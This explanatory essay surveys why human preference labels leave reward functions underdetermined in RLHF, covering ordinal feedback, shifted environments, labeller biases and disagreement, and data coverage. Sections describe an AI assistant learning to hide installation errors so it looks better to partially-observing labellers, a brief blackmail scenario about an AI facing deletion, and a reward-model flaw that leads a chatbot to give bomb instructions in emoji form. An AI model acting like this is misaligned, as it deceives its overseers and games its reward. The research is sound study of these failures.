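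This matters when training has to accept worse responses on one prompt to get better ones on another. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a medical error worth 100, while another makes small improvements worth 0.2 each on two other prompts. The second model is better on two of the three prompts, but the first is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm that receives only ordinal labels can always find the best available model. They also followed 100 validation examples through a run of DPO and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training was making trade-offs between prompts without any information from the labels about how to make them.

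Their remedy is to ask how much a person would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which took labellers 6–10% longer per example. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained on choices alone. Because only the first model had seen any amounts, and nobody actually paid, this is better evidence that the answers follow a pattern than that they measure what matters.

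If the noise may differ between responses, even exact choice rates no longer determine the rewards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response an average reward and a spread, and proves that comparisons alone cannot identify them. Its solution is to also ask people whether a single response exceeds each of two fixed standards. Suppose the standards lie at 0 and 1 on the reward scale, and that 84% of people place a response above the first and 50% above the second. If judgements are normally distributed, the response's average reward and standard deviation must both be 1.

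### When an order is enough

A ranking of the responses to each prompt is enough if the policy can respond to each prompt separately and only has to give the best response, because it doesn't matter how much better that response is than the others. The ranking may be insufficient when the policy has to use one approach for many prompts.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, analyse this case. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which query. The model cannot tell all queries apart. In the extreme case it must use a single strategy for everything. Here is a set of values that fits their example:

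| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Strategy C has the highest total, although it never comes first. Earlier work had shown that standard RLHF amounts to a Borda count, which here gives two points to each voter's first choice and one to the second. A wins with four points, against three for C. No other way of counting could solve the problem, because if C's values were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, every comparison would have the same result but A would be the best strategy.

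Zhao and colleagues proved that for any pretrained model and training algorithm, there is some goal for which even unlimited error-free comparisons produce a poor model. The best achievable model can outperform it by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. They argue that this affects reasoning most, because comparisons tend to penalise careful habits, such as backtracking, on the many problems that turn out not to need them.

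They report that the impossibility also holds for Bradley–Terry noise with linear scores. This does not contradict Skalse and colleagues, because comparisons that follow the logistic formula, with equal noise on every query, would reveal each difference in value and therefore which total is best. Comparisons that follow other formulas would not. For instance, if A's chance of winning were its value divided by the sum of the two values, multiplying all the values for one query by ten would leave the chance of every answer the same.

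### When the environment changes

A reward function would be more useful than a policy if developers could learn it in one environment and apply it in another. Skalse and colleagues found a severe obstacle to this involving the Q-function, which gives the average return from taking a given action in a given state and then following a certain policy.

An action's average reward does not determine how the reward depends on what happens next. Suppose an action succeeds or fails with equal probability, and its average reward is 5. Success and failure could be worth 5 each, or 10 and 0, or 1,010 and −1,000. Data that depends only on the Q-function cannot distinguish these cases. If the chance of success rises to 51%, the three averages become 5, 5.1 and 25.1. Other pairs of rewards with the same original average could produce any new average, positive or negative.

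Theorem 4.2 of their paper generalises this. For any source no more informative than a Q-function, and for any set of numbers, some reward function fits all the training data and has exactly those numbers as its average rewards wherever the probabilities have changed. The proof uses only the fact that two different probability distributions are linearly independent, so the equation that fixes the average under the old probabilities and the one that fixes it under the new probabilities always have a common solution.

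*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) strengthened the result for reward functions that developers infer from an agent's observed behaviour. Changing the probabilities for even one action in one state removes any guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policies. In the worst case, the learned and true reward functions come arbitrarily close to ranking all policies in opposite orders. The size of the change doesn't matter, because enormous reward values can compensate for a small change.

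They proved the same for a change in the discount factor. Potential shaping cancels only when the γ in the shaping formula matches the γ in the return. Otherwise, each step leaves a remainder proportional to Φ(s′), and Φ can be arbitrarily large. Rewards inferred from logistic comparisons of whole trajectories have this weakness too, since the comparisons leave the potentials of all states except the starting ones undetermined.

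Theorem 4.2 applies only to rewards that depend on the successor state s′. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, it cannot be redistributed between success and failure, and the Q-function determines it uniquely. Whether rewards can reasonably be independent of s′ depends on the task. It would be odd to value a medical treatment without considering whether the patient recovers, unless the description of the next state records the recovery and that state has its own reward.

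The theorem also doesn't cover logistic comparisons of individual trajectories. People who see one trajectory end in success and another in failure can judge the two endings separately, and their answers contain information that the Q-function lacks. People who judge a piece of advice only by its expected consequences provide data that the theorem does cover. Showing labellers what actually happened can therefore provide information that no number of additional judgements of expected consequences could.

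Another remedy is to learn in several environments. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) consider two experts who pursue the same rewards, which depend only on state and action, in different environments. Observing one expert leaves one unknown number per state. With S states, two experts leave 2S unknowns, but both sets must yield the same reward function. This requirement gives a system of linear equations, and the experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank 2S − 1. As with linear control systems, the environments must differ in enough independent ways.

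Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts can identify the reward if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, like the weather or a stock market that the agent is too small to influence. They also give conditions under which the data are enough to find the optimal policy in a particular new environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

### Choosing under the remaining ambiguity

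The test that Skalse and colleagues use determines only whether a given use tolerates the ambiguity. If it doesn't, the possible loss could be tiny or enormous. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test is purely qualitative and that its condition is often hard to check. They propose measuring the loss and then minimising it in the worst case.

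Their method starts from the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the feedback. For each possible decision x and each reward function r in the set, a number L(r, x) measures what the decision would lose if r were the true one. Most existing algorithms pick some member of the feasible set and act as if it were correct. The robust method chooses the decision whose largest loss is smallest:

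x* = the x that minimises max L(r, x) over all feasible r

In the gamble example, suppose that people have revealed only the order of the three outcomes, and that the lowest is worth 0 and the highest 10. The middle outcome could be worth anything in between. Always taking the gamble loses up to 5 if the middle outcome is worth almost 10, and always taking the middle outcome loses up to 5 if it is worth almost nothing. Tossing a coin to choose between them loses at most 2.5 on average, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

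Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If it is zero, at least one decision is optimal under every feasible reward function, and the feedback is informative in the control theorists' sense. A positive value measures how much the developers are risking. They can accept the risk or collect more feedback.

The two researchers also built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return that the feasible set allows and gives their midpoint. In a small simulation, Alice valued three kinds of object on a road. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback left a range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm's estimate was 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary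 feasible reward function could have produced an error of 1.64.

The guarantee is correct but weak, since the range includes both positive and negative values and the feedback had not shown which policy Alice preferred. It also depends on the feasible set. The researchers assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and without some such limit, purely ordinal feedback would allow differences of any size. Developers of large language models cannot search the whole set, so they could at best approximate the worst case with a sample of it. If the sampled reward functions all agreed about an untested situation, the estimated worst-case loss would be small, even if other reward functions that fit the labels equally well disagreed.

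## What people's answers measure

The results about unlimited comparisons assumed that the relation between rewards and people's answers is known. In practice, answers also depend on what people notice, what they believe and which mistakes they tend to make. Developers can rarely check answers against the true rewards, because they don't know those rewards for most responses. They therefore have to infer both the rewards and how people's answers relate to them from the same labels.

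### Goals and ways of pursuing them

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that no amount of behaviour can separate the two. The argument begins by describing a person as a pair. One half is a reward function R. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. The person's behaviour is then

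π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know π perfectly, including what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help.

The next premise is that many pairs of a planner and a reward function produce the same behaviour, π. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner could ignore the rewards and produce π regardless. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Whatever policy developers choose knowing only the behaviour, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest loss that any policy could have.

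Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then give three absurd pairs that are nearly as simple as any pair could be:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about a labeller who chose A |
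|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and follows π | Zero for everything | They want nothing, and choosing A is just what they do |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | They wanted to choose A for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | They hated choosing A, and always do what they hate |

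These three pairs are simple because a short program can build each of them from any other pair that fits. The program runs the other pair to obtain π and then adds a few lines, so none of the three can be much longer than the simplest pair that fits. A similar step turns the true pair into its opposite. It reverses the sign of every reward and adds a planner that pursues the reverse of the rewards it receives. If 73 labellers in 100 choose response A, the reward for A minus the reward for the other response is 1 if people tend to choose what they think better, and −1 if they tend to choose what they think worse.

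The last premise is that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture, based on how much detail a sensible account would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, so the account would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple method for deciding.

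This is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that a sensible account is complex, but any program that reproduces human behaviour must also be long, because that behaviour is complex. The shortest such program might well work by representing goals and pursuing them imperfectly, in which case the sensible pair would be about as simple as the absurd ones. Even then, simplicity would not clearly favour the sensible pair, and the reversed pair would be about as simple as the sensible one whether or not the conjecture is true.

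This matters to developers who want a policy that avoids the labellers' mistakes, because they need to know which answers were mistakes. Someone who only wants to predict labels doesn't need to, because all the pairs predict the same labels.

### Do modest assumptions break the tie?

People infer one another's preferences every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn by observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. One reply is that the assumptions needed are so modest that nobody would object to them, for example that people usually choose what they want.

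*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) considers a person who performs many tasks with the same unknown bias. This consistency is not enough to identify the person's reward, because their behaviour would look the same if they were consistently minimising the reverse of that reward. Researchers can rule this out by also assuming that the person is roughly rational, which is weaker than assuming the exact formula for their errors.

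Assuming that labellers are roughly rational rules out the labeller who hates every choice they make and the one who ignores rewards. The second pair in the table remains possible, because a labeller who wants exactly what they choose is perfectly rational. If labellers mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the inferred reward function will reward confidence as though they valued it.

Assuming that people are rational also fails to determine what they want when their beliefs are unknown. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one very unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and believe, given the odds, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, given his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are opposites,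 and she acts rationally under both. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if the observer assumes that she wants the same thing on both occasions.

Developers can estimate some labeller biases with queries whose correct answers they know. Suppose labellers compare pairs of equally good solutions to arithmetic problems and choose the longer one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, being longer adds about 0.5 to a response's apparent reward, and developers could subtract this amount from the longer response's reward on other prompts. But this correction assumes that length has the same effect on those prompts and that people never have a good reason to want a longer answer.

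*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) likens normative assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning, and concludes that nobody can learn human values from wholly unlabelled behaviour. Some of the assumptions it describes concern how preferences extend to new situations, and it considers a complete list too complex to write by hand. So the reply works against the most absurd pairs, but telling mistakes from values takes many more assumptions, some of which will be disputed.

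### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

Even people who make no systematic mistakes may not be answering the question that developers have in mind. Suppose they compare two clips of a vehicle that loses one point per step until it reaches its destination. In one clip the vehicle takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so anyone who only added up the points would be indifferent, but most people would probably prefer the first.

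Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two models of how people answer. In the usual one, which they call partial return, the logistic formula applies to the sum of the rewards in each clip. Their alternative applies it to regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If every action has a certain outcome,

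regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a given state onwards. If the vehicle starts ten steps from its destination, V(start) is −10. The clip that moves towards the destination has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, and the one that moves away has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time. Where chance plays a part, it judges actions by their average results, so buying a lottery ticket remains a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

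Knox and colleagues proved that, in three situations, people's answers can leave the best policy undetermined even when people follow the summed-reward model exactly and answer every possible query of a given length.

Error-free answers are one such situation, because they only rank outcomes, and a ranking was not enough to decide about the gamble in the earlier example. The problem can also arise without gambling. Suppose quitting a task has a penalty of 10, and finishing it takes two steps with penalties of either 4 each or 6 each. Each step is better than quitting in both cases, so comparisons of single steps look the same. But the total penalty for finishing is 8 in the first case and 12 in the second, so finishing is better than quitting only in the first.

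Noise does not help when tasks can vary in length. Changing the vehicle's reward from −1 to +1 per step adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so every comparison stays the same, but the best policy changes from reaching the destination quickly to never arriving. Comparing clips of different lengths would distinguish the two rewards, as the result about fragments implies, but Knox and colleagues assume pairs of equal length. They found that learning from summed rewards failed catastrophically in simple games of this kind unless they added a workaround.

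In the remaining situation, people compare clips of a single step and the discount factor is unknown. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 immediately, and another earns nothing now but leads to a reward of 1.5 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first action is better because the later reward is worth only 0.75. With a factor of 0.9, the second is better because the later reward is worth 1.35. Comparisons of single steps never involve a later reward, so they contain no information about the discount factor. Most feedback training of language models has treated each response as a single step.

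Labels based on regret avoid all three problems. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the highest-ranked clips show which actions are optimal in each state. Unlimited labels therefore determine the set of optimal policies, with or without noise, although they may leave the rewards ambiguous. But this information comes from the labeller, who must already recognise optimal behaviour. That is a strong assumption for tasks in which developers hope the model will outperform people.

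In a delivery game with labellers recruited online, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and that reward functions learned with the regret model tended to produce better policies. Chatbot training offers less of a test between the two models, because the standard method for single responses can be derived from either. The models mainly differ when people judge parts of a longer task.

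### Can people learn to answer as a model assumes?

Instead of finding a formula that fits people, developers could try to make people fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a similar delivery game. They taught participants what everything in the game was worth, showed them pairs of paths, and measured how well each model predicted their choices compared with those of a control group. The table gives the result for each model they aimed at:

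| Intervention | Participants per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying each path's summed reward or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in one game, then labelling another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

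In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups said which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making. The researchers suspect that training for regret did not carry over to the new game because the calculations tired people out. The control group's choices were already closer to regret than to summed reward, which also left less room for improvement.

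Another experiment added tunnels that led to random places. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. It did not make answers significantly more consistent with those two criteria, but it significantly moved them towards regret. Developers therefore cannot assume that a new wording will have the effect they intend.

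Labels that fit an assumed formula more closely did not always lead to a better learned reward. People trained to use one such formula, the sum of rewards, did so more consistently than the control group, but the reward functions learned from their labels performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of summed rewards, which could not determine what the developers needed.

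These experiments offer a partial way round Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since developers can influence the planner instead of only inferring it. However, the researchers had to set the rewards themselves to be able to check that people followed the intended rule. Nobody can make the same check on labellers who judge by their own unknown standard. The groups were also small, and evaluating a long conversation is much harder than counting points on a map.

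### Judging from a partial view

A labeller may follow the assumed rule and still be wrong about what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses people who see only part of an AI model's work. From what they see, they form a belief about what might have happened, and the logistic formula applies to the average return under that belief. Standard training treats their answers as if they had seen everything, so it rewards whatever looks good to them.

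In the researchers' example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. The labeller sees only the log, so when the log doesn't mention a package, the labeller can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

Suppose, for example, that a successful installation is worth 10, a skipped one 0, a failure with a visible error −5 and a failure with a hidden error −8. Half of all attempts succeed. The assistant earns an average of (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 if it shows errors and (10 − 8)/2 = 1 if it hides them. But if the labeller thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means a hidden failure rather than a skipped installation, they will value silence at −0.8. Hiding errors then appears to earn (10 − 0.8)/2 = 4.6, so training favours it. With these values, hiding errors looks better whenever the labeller thinks the chance of a hidden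 failure is below 62.5%.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy appears better than the best policy while also making people overestimate it more. Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, overjustification. A labeller who assumes that silence means the assistant did nothing may favour long, distracting logs that prove the work was done. People underestimate the resulting policy less than the best one, but its true return is lower. The researchers proved that if the situation fully determines what people see, any policy that wrongly looks optimal to labellers must have at least one of these faults when compared with a truly optimal policy that does not look optimal.

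Suppose developers knew exactly what labellers believed after every observation. Unlimited labels would then reveal the average return that labellers expect after each observation, up to a constant. If G is the true return function, another function fits the labels exactly when it has the form

G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is any return function whose average is zero under every belief that labellers form. This resembles the rank condition for linear systems. The beliefs act as measurements, and G′ is a direction in which they measure nothing.

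In the example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If labellers consider the two cases equally likely, their answers measure only the average value of the two, say 10. Each case could be worth 10, or success with hiding could be worth 1,000 and success without it −980. A policy trained on the second pair of values would learn to hide errors, even though the developers had modelled the labellers' beliefs correctly.

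Knowing the beliefs can also remove the ambiguity completely. A return must be the sum of rewards for individual states, and this requirement may exclude every G′ except zero, as it does in another of the researchers' examples, where the assistant chooses between brief and detailed logs. In such cases, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four simulated settings. Standard training never produced the best policy, while training that accounted for beliefs produced it in three. The theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain in one of those three, so the researchers attributed that success to luck. The simulated labellers' beliefs were known precisely, whereas real people's beliefs differ and seldom cover every detail of a computer's state. It may be more practical to model what people expect about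 the few features that affect the reward, or to pay for some labels from people who have seen everything.

### When labellers disagree

Up to this point the labels could all have come from one person. Developers usually pool labels from many people, and a percentage then hides who chose what. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference on a query. They cannot separate lasting disagreement from random variation, or from people who have no preference and guess. Three populations that all choose response A 73% of the time show the difference:

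| Population | Two different people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | People who would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 73% of the time | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| 73% always choose A and 27% always choose B | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 46% always choose A and 54% guess | 39% | 27% | 54% |

The Bradley–Terry model assigns all three cases the same difference in reward, about 1, but each calls for a different response. Developers might average out the noise in the first, offer different groups different behaviour in the second, and ask a clearer question in the third. Asking the same person twice measures the lasting disagreement, and an option to abstain measures how many people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on synthetic data, and their proof assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first, though real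 labellers may remember what they said.

Pooled choices can also favour the option with the lower average reward. Suppose 70% of people prefer A with a reward difference of 1, and 30% prefer B with a difference of 4. On average, B is better by 0.5, but the logistic formula gives A about 52% of the votes because a strong preference still counts as one vote. A population in which everyone slightly prefers A, by 0.07, would produce the same percentage. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, and that DPO's ranking follows the Borda count.

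Repeating the question does not fully solve this problem. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that for any fixed number of repetitions, two populations can give identically distributed answers and still have opposite average rankings.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that rankings of three or more responses can identify hidden types of preference in a population, but binary comparisons cannot. For example, half of one population might rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while half of a second population ranks them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so anonymous comparisons of pairs can't distinguish them. One ranking from each person would, because it shows which choices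 the same person makes.

Ouyang and colleagues' labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so their data contained some of this information. A single reward model gives each response one score for everybody, so it cannot represent this information. Even if developers identified every type, they would still have to decide how much weight to give each, which labellers' rankings cannot determine.

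### When people have no settled preference

All these methods assume that people have preferences before anyone asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that they often don't. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor describes its results as a survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. Their preferences can depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them, and their answers can depend on the order of the questions. After a difficult choice, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their initial preference was weak.

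If people make up their minds while answering, there may be no earlier preference for a question about an unfamiliar case to measure. Asking again might not reveal this, because someone who guessed the first time and then grew attached to the answer would repeat it, making the guess look like a lasting preference.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues in reply that values have a rational structure, in which people want some things because they lead to others, so an observer can infer a person's attitudes to cases that person has never met. Somebody who wants to stay healthy because illness is painful will presumably want to avoid a painful disease they have never heard of. By the same reasoning, an AI model that understands people well should easily infer how they would feel about a large catastrophe.

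This reply is convincing where a new case connects clearly to values that people already hold. Few labellers will have considered what an AI model should do if it learns from a company's emails that it is about to be wiped, but most object to blackmail. The reply is weaker where those values conflict. If the same emails contained evidence of fraud, people might care about both privacy and the victims without having decided which matters more. A label on a query about reporting the fraud might then record a decision the labeller made on the spot, and different wording might have produced the opposite decision. The inference also assumes that a person's values fit together rationally, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation cannot establish such assumptions.

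## What a finite dataset leaves unmeasured

Labellers can answer only a limited number of queries, even if their preferences are settled and they answer exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Some differences between responses may appear in thousands of these queries and others in none. Control engineers use the rank condition to look for such gaps, and a very similar test applies to feedback data if the reward is a weighted sum of features.

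### The feature-difference matrix

Suppose each response has d features, collected in a list φ, and its reward is w·φ, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights w. A comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' features, z = φ₁ − φ₂, because the difference in reward is w·z. The counterpart of the engineers' matrix of recorded states and inputs is the average outer product of these differences,

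Σ = (z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ)/n

where n is the number of comparisons and zzᵀ is a square table containing the product of every two entries of z. For any direction v, the number vᵀΣv is the average of (v·z)² over all comparisons. It is zero only if no two compared responses differed in that direction, and then adding any multiple of v to the weights leaves every predicted label unchanged. If Σ has full rank, no such direction exists, and unlimited answers to the same queries would determine every weight.

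*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) applies this condition to DPO and points out that a varied pool of responses is necessary but not sufficient, because developers may never compare the pairs that differ. Rankings also supply fewer independent differences than comparisons. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons but at most eight independent differences, because the differences between one response and the other eight determine the rest.

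*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) mentions a simple case in which every response has its own feature. The labels can then determine the rewards, up to a constant, if a chain of comparisons connects all the responses. If people compared A only with B and C only with D, no number of labels would show whether A is better than C.

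Zhu and colleagues also bound the error of the fitted weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(ŵ − w)) ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

Here ŵ contains the fitted weights and w the true ones, B is an assumed limit on the length of w, and C is a constant. The number γ is smaller if rewards can differ widely, because nearly unanimous labels give little information about the size of a difference. The term λI, where λ is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix, keeps the formula usable when Σ lacks full rank.

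If λ is negligible, the left side is the typical error in the predicted reward differences of the compared pairs, and the bound on it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In a direction where Σ is zero, the left side is zero however wrong the weights are, so the bound doesn't limit the error there. Raising λ only restores the bound B that the developers assumed at the start. The constraint is almost as weak for a direction that appears in a single comparison. That comparison contributes only 1/n to Σ, so labels on other differences never tighten the estimate.

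### One unlucky label

Zhu and colleagues use an example with four responses to one prompt to show how this can affect a policy. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if someone prefers B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All comparisons but one are between A and B, whose features differ by (0, 1, 0). The remaining comparison is between B and C, which differ by (1, 0, 0). The matrix is therefore

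Σ = (1/n) × [1 0 0; 0 n−1 0; 0 0 0]

With 1,000 comparisons, the numbers on the diagonal are 0.001, 0.999 and 0.

C is better than B by 1, so the Bradley–Terry model gives a 27% chance that the labeller will choose B. If that happens, this choice is the only evidence about the first weight. It suggests that the weight is positive, and fitting makes the weight as large as the developers' limits allow. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to add up to zero and the weight vector to have a length of at most 2. If the many comparisons of A and B have put the second weight near its true value of 0.1, these limits allow a first weight of about 1.36, which gives the fitted rewards in the table.

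A policy that picks the highest fitted reward now chooses A, whose true reward is 1.0 below D's. If the second weight had come out negative, the policy would have chosen B, whose true reward is 1.1 below D's. Another million comparisons of A and B would make the second weight more precise but would not correct the first, so the chance of this failure stays at about 27%. Zhu and colleagues proved that the average loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one. In their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error measured by Σ fell as predicted while the policy remained poor.

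Developers might not notice that they have too little data on B and C. Of the 1,000 comparisons, 999 are between A and B, and the fitted model predicts the choice rate for that pair almost perfectly. It would also do very well on a test of new comparisons drawn in the same proportions. Moving some of the queries to B and C would solve the problem, and a later section gives the number.

No comparison measures the third feature at all. This does no harm in the original example, where that feature is zero for all four responses. But suppose we add a response E with the features (0, 0, 1). Its true reward is 0.9, the highest of the five. If the first two weights were correct, requiring the weights to add up to zero would rank E first. After the unlucky label, the same requirement gives E a reward of −1.46, the lowest of the five.

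That requirement is harmless when every response has its own feature, because adding a constant to every weight then raises all rewards equally. In this example, adding 1 to every weight would raise A's reward by 2 and those of B, D and E by 1, but leave C's unchanged, so the requirement is a substantive assumption about the rewards. Without it, the third weight could be anything, and the labels would be equally probable whether E's reward was 0.9 or −100. Ordinary training would leave the third weight at its initial value, so E's reward would depend on a number that no labeller had influenced.

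### Pessimism and its price

One remedy is pessimism, which discounts responses that the comparisons cover poorly. Zhu and colleagues keep every set of weights that lies within the error bound of ŵ and score each policy by the lowest reward that any of these sets would give it. In the four-response example, with rewards measured relative to C, this amounts to

cautious reward = ŵ·φ − f × √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)

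where f is the width of the error bound and the calculation leaves out the unused third feature. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and f is 0.04. The deduction is about 4 for A and B, which differ from C in the direction that only one comparison measured. For D it is 0.04. The cautious rewards are therefore about −2.5 for A, −2.6 for B, 0 for C and 0.06 for D, so the policy correctly chooses D. With more comparisons of A and B, the deduction for D would shrink towards zero while those for A and B stayed at about 4.

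This method requires less data coverage than full identification does. Its loss is at most a constant times the error bound times √(φ\*ᵀΣ⁻¹φ\*), where φ\* is the vector of average features of the best policy's responses, measured relative to a reference chosen by the developers. The comparisons therefore have to cover what the best policy would do, but they can leave other directions nearly unmeasured. The controllers in van Waarde and colleagues' examples succeeded for a similar reason. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

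Pessimism may reject a good response only because it is unfamiliar. In the extended example, nothing limits how low E's reward might be, so pessimism chooses D instead and gives up 0.8 in reward. The guarantee holds against any policy, not only the best one, but it is strong only against policies that the data cover well. This limitation is serious if developers hope that training will discover better responses than those people have already judged.

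Pessimism is also hard to compute for a large network. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model instead. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, doubt that this penalty is strong enough, because a policy can stay close to the starting model on average and still make a particular response exponentially more likely.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy under the penalty never changes a response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). Wu and colleagues proved that, in this case, the number of labels needed grows about as fast for plain estimates as for pessimistic ones as the permitted loss falls. But the constants can be large. One of their bounds, for labels collected during training,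 contains the factor e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

The result for fixed data still requires the data to cover the ideal policy, which, under the penalty, gives some probability to everything the starting model might write. The four-response example does not meet this requirement. Suppose the starting model writes each response equally often and β is 1. The ideal policy would write A or B 27% of the time, but after the unlucky label, the plain estimate produces a policy that writes A or B 80% of the time.

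### Low error and a bad policy

In a summary of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) consider the same danger without assuming that rewards are weighted sums of features. They call a distribution of training data safe if every reward model whose average error on it is low enough leads to a policy with an acceptable loss. The loss runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

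Their result implies that any distribution that includes every possible response is safe if the average error is small enough. The permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is one in a million and developers will accept a loss of 0.1, the average error must be below roughly one ten-millionth of the range of rewards. Language models can write so many responses that the rarest would be far less probable than that, so the real requirement would be far stricter.

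Fluri and colleagues proved that, for any fixed level of error, a data distribution is unsafe if some bad policy produces only responses that are rare enough in it. A reward model can then be accurate almost everywhere and give those responses enormous scores with little effect on its average error. Training favours high-scoring responses, so it can turn a mistake on one response in a million into the policy's usual behaviour.

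Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful answers in ordinary English, all with low rewards, but almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Suppose these emoji answers have a probability of one in a million under the starting model and a true reward of 0, while refusals make up nearly all the rest and have a reward of 1. If the reward model's only mistake is to give the emoji answers a 3, its average error is 0.000003. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an emoji answer by e^20, or about 485 million, and the ideal policy for this reward model produces one 99.8% of the time.

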